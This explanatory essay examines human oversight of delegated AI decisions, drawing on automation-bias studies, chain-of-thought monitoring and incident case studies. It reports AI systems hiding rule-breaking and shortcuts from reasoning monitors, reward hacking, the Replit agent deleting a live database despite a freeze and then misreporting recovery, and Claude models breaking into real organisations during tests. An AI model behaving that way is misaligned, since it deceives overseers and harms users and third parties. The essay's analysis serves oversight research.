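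Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard on other grounds. People can choose an algorithm's design and change it later, but they cannot rewire a colleague's brain. They are therefore more responsible for the algorithm's decisions than for the colleague's, and should by default hold the algorithm to a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that an algorithm's design is often easier to inspect than a brain. This seems right for a flight-control system with too few sensors. It is much less clear that inspecting a large neural network will turn up an explanation, though on their argument people have a duty to look for one. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept a double standard in one situation. They would accept it if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would then be little reason to settle for a machine only as good as a person.

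### Reading the model's own account

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully recorded how a model reached its decision, it would solve much of the problem. An officer could check the steps, a claimant could dispute them, and an engineer could look for the one that went wrong.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals misconduct that its final answer does not show. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an AI agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its software tools. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that its instructions clearly ruled out one way of continuing and that it could safely refuse. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about hiding it.

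The text could be even more useful for catching an unintentional mistake. A claims system that misreads a new form might write that the household has no tenancy agreement. An officer who has the agreement would see the error immediately, but only if she reads both, which is a separate difficulty.

A model's written reasoning stops being informative if training teaches the model to keep certain things out of it. OpenAI showed in experiments that when developers penalise bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model learns, under enough pressure, to hide them there. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi explains that developers should therefore reward a model for its results and never for how its reasoning looks, because people use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

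*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, while signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

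Someone who monitors such a model by reading its reasoning could think that a growing problem was shrinking. At the start, out of every 100 shortcuts the model takes, it mentions 89 and leaves out 11. If shortcuts increase in line with the signs of them, there are 126 by the end, of which it mentions 80 and leaves out 46. The number of shortcuts has grown by about a quarter, but a monitor who counted the mentions would think it had fallen by about a tenth, and one who searched for the telltale words would think it had fallen by more than half.

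This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the small run. Google's practice is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the small run as an example of why.

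The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning would have been well worthwhile. But Google knew how many it left out only because it could also check the solutions for shortcuts. A housing office would often have no second way to check. The pressure could also arise without an accident. If officers rated the system's explanations for clarity and the supplier trained the next version on those ratings, the system could learn to write what officers like to read.

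Some models may need little training to do this. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

A model's description of its finished work can mislead in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of the tasks in a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, and its accounts of its solutions sounded so honest that the few reports of cheating looked like errors by the automatic grader. Comparing those accounts with the code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in Fable's descriptions differed slightly from those in its solutions, but by enough to matter.

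### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model using the numbers inside it rather than relying on the text it writes. A common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular concept in those numbers. A probe that works well can show that a model represents a concept that is absent from its written output.

In 2026, akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reported that probes on an Anthropic model during training picked up signals associated with "desperation". These signals rose sharply before the model began to exploit flaws in its scoring and dropped once it had succeeded. akulakov compares this to a software developer who has been stuck for hours and starts faking results to make a test pass. If the pattern is reliable, AI developers could use the signal as an alarm.

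That comparison goes further than the evidence. A signal that rises before cheating helps to predict it, but both might result from something else, such as how hard the task is. To find out whether the signal contributes to the cheating, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changed too. Even then, they would know something about when the model cheats, but not why it chose one shortcut over another.

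Other researchers are studying how such habits arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common. In this kind of training, developers reward some results more than others. Until now researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively. The method could help a developer remove the cause of a bad habit, whereas the accidental penalty at Google mainly removed mentions of the habit. However, it deals with how often a trait occurs across a model's behaviour, so it would not explain why the office refused a particular claimant.

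Much of this work looks for cheating and concealment, but a system can do serious harm without either. For example, if a claims system were misreading a new form, a probe for desperation would probably find nothing unusual, because the system would not have run into any difficulty.

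## Does human approval remove the risk?

When a claims system misreads a form and nothing inside the model looks unusual, the office can still have an officer approve each decision before it takes effect. Governments and AI companies often recommend this safeguard. It works if the officer notices the mistake and can stop the decision. In experiments, people notice obvious mistakes fairly often and subtle ones much less often, and their corrections can make a good system's decisions worse.

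### What a reviewer needs

The officer is a real check on the system only if she has information, competence, time and the power to refuse. She must see the documents behind a claim, because a screen that shows only "no tenancy agreement" gives her no reason to doubt it. She must know housing law well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and it helps to know where this particular system tends to fail.

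If a file takes six minutes to read, a batch of 200 takes 20 hours. An officer who has to approve the batch in one hour has 18 seconds per file.

A claims reviewer's power to overrule an AI system depends on her working conditions as well as the law. If she can approve a claim with one click, but has to write an explanation to overrule the system and falls behind her monthly target when she does, she will probably object only in the worst cases. She then has real authority over very few of the two hundred claims she reviews, even though she has formal authority over all of them.

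The check fails if any of these four things is missing. If each is in place for 90 per cent of claims, independently of the others, all four are in place for only about 66 per cent.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists similar requirements for people who supervise AI agents. Supervisors have to know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Passi and Singh complain that developers and policymakers concentrate on intervention, for example by providing a pause button. Someone who cannot tell what the agent has done will not know when to press it, as Wiener also argued about the off switch.

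### Why a better system can get worse supervision

In 2019 Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that people supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable. They start from a puzzle Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether the computer got it right. Bainbridge also noted that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour.

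A supervisor who often finds errors in a system's work stays alert. When errors become rare, she starts to assume there are none and turns to her other work. Research in aviation, shipping and industrial control has found this complacency in both experts and novices, and training does little to reduce it. The supervisor is therefore least likely to be checking when a good system makes one of its occasional mistakes, and her inattention matters unless the system is very nearly perfect.

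Zerilli and colleagues conclude that organisations should not generally use a decision tool where the stakes are high unless it is significantly better than people at the task. They make an exception for some tools that are visibly imperfect. A parole board might use a rough estimate of the risk of reoffending, because the estimate draws on more records than any judge could read and the board knows not to trust it blindly. They still urge great caution, since the tool may improve and the board may become complacent without noticing.

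They also recommend splitting decisions up, so that software handles only what it does almost perfectly and people keep work that holds their attention. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. In 2018 it planned to let software accept simple claims and pass all the others to staff. The software could not refuse anyone, so its mistakes might waste public money but would not directly deprive an injured person of treatment. However, staff would see only the claims that the software had not accepted, and might read them with suspicion, like officers with a ranked list.

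A system that judged last year's claims better than every officer may still fail when a factory closes and brings in different kinds of claims. By then the officers have stopped reading the claims they approve, so their approval won't catch the system's mistakes.

### What reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error.

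The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

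Participants who had to enter corrections judged 68 per cent of the suggestions correctly, against 66 per cent for those who did not. Approving every suggestion unread would have scored 43 per cent. Both groups did only about ten points better than the 57 per cent they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion.

The extra work of entering a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not suffer. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

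How often participants caught an error depended on its type. They caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. A misread form probably belongs with these harder errors, because the number on the officer's screen looks normal and she has to know what the form means to see that it is wrong.

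People who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. An office might therefore benefit from having sceptics do some of its reviewing.

These participants earned £1.95 for the task and had no stake in the result, so they may have done worse than professionals would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which used experts working on tasks from their own field. Other studies of experts doing realistic work found some bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

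Experts can also be swayed by wrong AI advice, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. They recorded their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice. In 67 cases they then moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25 per cent to agree with the AI, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the experts' errors larger.

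The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so experts must have accepted wrong advice more than 7 per cent of the times they received it.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 0.5 medium.

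People working with AI did better than people working alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Measured against the better of the two, the combination gained when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

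A simple calculation shows how a conscientious reviewer can do damage. Let a be the share of the system's proposals that are right, c the share of wrong proposals that she corrects, and f the share of right proposals that she overturns by mistake. She improves the results only if

(1 − a)·c > a·f.

Suppose an officer corrects 70 per cent of wrong proposals and overturns 5 per cent of right ones. For every 1,000 claims she reviews, the outcome is:

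| Share of proposals that are right | Wrong proposals | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 40 | 100 fewer mistakes |
| 98% | 20 | 14 | 49 | 35 more mistakes |

The reviewer does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 93 per cent of the time, even though she is as careful as before. Complacency would lead her to correct fewer mistakes, but it might also lead her to add fewer.

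The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but in a housing office they are not equal. If officers review only refusals, a mistaken reversal costs the office some money, while a wrong refusal that they miss may make a family lose its home. A reviewer could therefore be well worth employing even if she lowers the system's overall accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since. If the pattern they found still holds, adding a person should now lower accuracy for more decisions. That would strengthen the case for choosing carefully which decisions people review and what they look for.

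### Do reviewers lose their skill?

An officer who is competent when the system arrives may lose that competence if the system does most of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without the software, 795 from about three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after.

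Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent, about a fifth lower, and the drop persisted when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed that winter may explain part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they have used AI.

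A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations at first, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

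The two studies are hard to reconcile. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it. The Polish doctors switched between days with it and days without, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. The studies also counted different growths. The software may even teach beginners something. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better later, though six is a very small sample.

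On this evidence, loss of skill is plausible but not established. It may also be less likely in colonoscopy than in batch approval of claims, because a doctor using the software still steers the instrument and looks at the bowel throughout, while an officer who approves batches stops reading files. Three months is also short compared with the years an office might use a claims system.

### Approving what an agent does

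*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make all these problems worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks its user for permission to continue. Users get tired and approve without looking. They also gradually lose the knowledge they need to catch mistakes, because they no longer do the work themselves.

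Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train the next version on it. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will produce more such summaries.

Research on older kinds of automation supports this position paper's claims about attention and trust. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on users' own reports, and the training loop they describe is a prediction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise their agents, notes that most research on oversight has dealt with conventional AI.

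One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. That difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail.

Passi and Singh are more concerned with who takes the blame. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh contrast this with the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. A user who looked only at the results might never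 have known about the attempted change.

A user in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that she had little chance of preventing, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Wiener worried that officials would shift responsibility onto machines, but here an institution shifts it onto an official who signed a decision that she did not really make.

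Passi and Singh want developers and the organisations that use agents to share the responsibility. Developers would make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Organisations would give supervisors time, training and authority, and arrange independent reviews when something goes wrong. These recommendations come from fieldwork that included a computational biology laboratory, and they seem to suit a benefits office equally well. However, Samir Passi co-wrote both the report and the position paper, so the two documents' agreement is not independent confirmation.

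### Can anything keep reviewers alert?

An office can plant errors in the system's proposals to see whether its officers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such drills and suggest that an officer who misses an error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Zerilli and colleagues found the idea promising in 2019, partly because planted errors make a good system seem less reliable and so keep people watching. These claims still need testing in real offices.

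The results of a drill depend on which errors the office plants. Beck's participants caught four in five garbled numbers but fewer than one in three errors about the rules. The office can also plant only the errors it has thought of, which may not include a misread form.

Another approach is to make people think before they approve. A reviewer might have to record her own decision before seeing the system's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that such measures can reduce overreliance, although users tend to dislike them. Some overreliance remains, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had recorded their own estimates and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. The measures also take time, because an officer who forms her own view of every claim has to read every file, and the office then loses most of the saving it bought the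 system for.

Regular practice without the system is the natural remedy for loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose it but do not test it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has adopted a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which includes requirements for maintaining competence. The curriculum is based on experts' judgement about what should work, reached through a formal consensus process.

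Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out may help more than giving them explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most of the research had overlooked ways for people to learn, such as finding out whether they had been right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that provided this feedback. Studies that provided explanations had good results if they also gave feedback and poor results if they did not. Because these comparisons are between different studies, they cannot show that feedback caused the better results. But a housing office could easily try giving feedback, for example by sending each officer the outcome of every appeal against a refusal she approved.

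A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, in which people miss a real problem. Selective prediction would not help with the misread form if the system were confident in its reading.

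### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as the benefits office's, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

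Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not list time, but an office that gives an officer 18 seconds per file could hardly claim to support that officer.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force a few days earlier postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

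The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. It also softens an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

A supplier can meet much of Article 14 through good design, for instance by showing the tenancy agreement beside the proposed refusal and making it as easy to reject a proposal as to approve it. The requirement about overreliance is less likely to help, because awareness offers little protection. A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered studies in which explicit warnings did not reduce automation bias.

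For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. But Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people make less effort when they share a monitoring task. If each reviewer relies on the other and misses half, both will miss 25 per cent, only slightly less than the 30 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

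Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at every decision. The evidence suggests that an office can comply if "effectively" means that its officers can intervene and sometimes do. It probably cannot comply if the word means that they reliably catch the system's mistakes, at least while they approve claims in batches of two hundred. An office could test its officers by planting errors about the rules as well as garbled numbers, and publish how many of each they caught.

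## What do real failures of delegated decisions show?

Australia's Robodebt scheme closely resembled the benefits office in its final year. Officials let a formula decide that people on benefits had been overpaid, and for more than four years they demanded repayments without a legal basis. Three other failures have official or first-hand accounts detailed enough to compare with it: the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, an AI coding agent's deletion of a live company database in July 2025, and a set of cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' systems.

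The same four questions apply to each failure. What authority did people hand over? Did they understand how the system reached its decisions? Did anyone intend the harm? Would handing over less authority have prevented it?

### Robodebt

An Australian's benefit depends on what she earns each fortnight, but the tax office data gave her income for the whole year. The scheme used "income averaging" to compare that data with the incomes people had reported (The New Daily, 2023). This meant dividing the yearly figure by 26 and assuming the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

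Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of those fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), the formula gives an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 although she owes nothing. The method is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which excludes anyone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest.

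Before Robodebt, an officer who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records and then decide whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

The department could not claim that the method was too opaque to check, because anyone who can divide by 26 can see where it fails. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its central findings, as summarised by the Australian financial regulator APRA (2024), were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act.

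Estimates of the damage vary. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. This figure is smaller partly because officials did not collect every debt they raised. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, though that statement comes from a government that had defeated the one responsible. In 2020 the earlier government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero, but this could not repair all the harm. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission heard from mothers whose children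 had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Robodebt scheme lasted so long even though people kept finding the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia points to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the formula kept producing the same error in other people's files. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devotes a section of its report to the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme: the lawyers involved, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. It took a Federal Court case in late 2019 to stop it.

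Ministers and officials wanted savings, and nothing suggests that they wanted to bill people who owed nothing. But The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, and a passage of the commission's report reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference fits this better than any kind of accident.

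Robodebt's false debts therefore resulted from both the authority given to the formula and the aims of the officials. If the formula had only flagged files for an officer to investigate, most of the false debts would never have been issued. Officials who cared whether the debts were lawful would also have prevented them, even with the same software.

Automation removed two checks on this policy. Clerks with calculators could have averaged incomes too, so a sceptic could call it an unlawful policy that happened to involve a computer. But clerks would have had to spend time on every debt, which limits how many a department can raise, and some would have noticed a payslip that contradicted the calculation. The case also counts against the idea that understanding a system makes it safe to delegate to. The tribunal members understood the formula and had good arguments against it, but they had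 no power to switch it off.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, fell nearly 1,000 points, recovered most of the loss within minutes, and closed 348 points down. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their final findings under 30 September 2010, so explaining about half an hour of trading took them almost five months.

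Share prices were already falling before the crash, and buyers were pulling back. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow had lost 161 points by two o'clock amid worries about Greek debt and the British election. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that standing offers to buy the contract had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

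At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell E-Minis worth $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' summary, reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), such a seller can choose how much human judgement to involve. This one used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The program finished in 20 minutes. A sale of that size would normally take up to five hours, according to a press account in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

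The instruction contained a feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers hold a position for seconds, buy many of them and resell them, often to each other. If this lifts the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, four times as many, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. The programmers had treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but in a panic it can mean that the market can absorb less. Within four minutes the E-Mini fell by about 3 per cent.

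Human approval could hardly have helped at that pace. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return and the price to start recovering. The safeguard only had to detect that prices were moving too fast, without working out why, which was an easier task than the one Wiener's operator faced.

Many individual shares went on falling after the pause. The automated systems that normally bought them had stopped trading when prices moved suddenly, and some of the firms running those systems then stayed out of the market. So abruptly taking decisions back from machines did harm here as well, because everyone else had come to depend on those machines to keep buying.

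The selling program was transparent, since its rule fits in one sentence, but people did not understand what it would do in combination with hundreds of other programs on a thin market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the E-Mini during the hour the regulators examined. Nobody could have predicted the crash from a complete explanation of any one firm's software.

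The selling firm, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had disrupted the market, and there is no sign that it meant to disrupt it. But in 2015 US authorities charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his home in London, with trying to mislead others about demand by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He had done this on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. He had used the same trick on many other days without setting off a crash, which suggests that the state of the market mattered more than his dishonesty.

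Giving the program less authority would probably have helped. An instruction to stop selling if the price fell by 2 per cent would have cost the firm little. The harder problem is that no single principal had delegated control of the whole market. Each firm delegated a small set of trades, for sensible reasons, and would have found little wrong if it had reviewed only its own program. The authority that mattered was the programs' combined authority, which only the exchange and the regulators were in a position to limit.

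### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was posting a daily account of his attempt to build an application with it. On the ninth day he reported that the agent had erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, despite a freeze that barred it from changing anything without his permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

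Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's authority but not its access, to use the terms from the benefits office example. A human contractor usually treats such an order as binding, but to the agent it was one more piece of text to take into account, and the agent's commands still worked.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" at seeing what looked like an empty database. This account is weak evidence of the cause. The agent had broken an explicit rule, and Lemkin also complained that it had invented data earlier in the project. Misalignment would explain this behavior, but so would losing track of an instruction, and a single episode cannot show which was the cause.

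Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate the database that the agent experiments on from the one that customers use, and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Both measures work whether an agent is confused or disobedient, so Replit did not need to settle which this one was. This makes it a fairly clear case in which giving the agent less power to act would have prevented the harm.

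Human engineers also delete databases by mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other firms' code, erased its live database, and the company lost about six hours of data because several of its backup methods did not work. Both the engineer and the AI agent had been trusted with a destructive command and used it in the wrong place. But GitLab's engineer knew what he had done and could help repair it, whereas Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed the agent. He could check the agent's claim with one click. A user who had also given the agent control of the backups would have had less reason to doubt it.

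### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

AI developers test how well their models can hack to decide which safeguards to add before a release. Typically the model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that a misconfiguration had left some of these tests connected to the internet, and that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems. A longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, and did not limit where they could search.

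The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data, came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and took and altered that company's user records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers download code from. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that screen new software, installed it, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's database. An unreleased research model decided it had reached a replica of the whole internet, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

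In a test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and it also looked elsewhere and broke into a third party's machine. Engineers give a lot of thought to whether people can stop an AI agent, but this agent had no working way to hand the job back.

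### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been given false information and arguably drew a reasonable conclusion from it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this might do harm. It still found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

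This verdict draws on two experiments. In the first, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly attributed the evidence to real systems about 1 per cent of the time. In the second, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then remarked that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It went on acting outside the test about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs.

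Telling the model plainly that the machine it was dealing with was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. If other agents behave similarly, a rule stated at the start of a thirty-hour task may have little effect by the end, and users may need to repeat an order like Lemkin's freeze at each step or, better, build it into the software.

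Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In replays it acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model was wrong about what it was authorised to do, and telling it the truth about its permissions would probably have been enough to stop it.

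### Bad aims or misplaced authority?

The authority test is harder to apply here than it first seems. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. But isolation limits access rather than authority, and nobody had decided to give a model authority over real companies. Anthropic had delegated the choice of targets and methods for many hours, with no person or program monitoring in real time. Requiring live approval of each new target would also have prevented most of the harm, provided the reviewer could tell a real company from a fictional one.

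Better aims would also have helped, and Anthropic could have chosen them. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting this, and one without those exercises and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards dropping the exercises as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In later simulations designed to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models.

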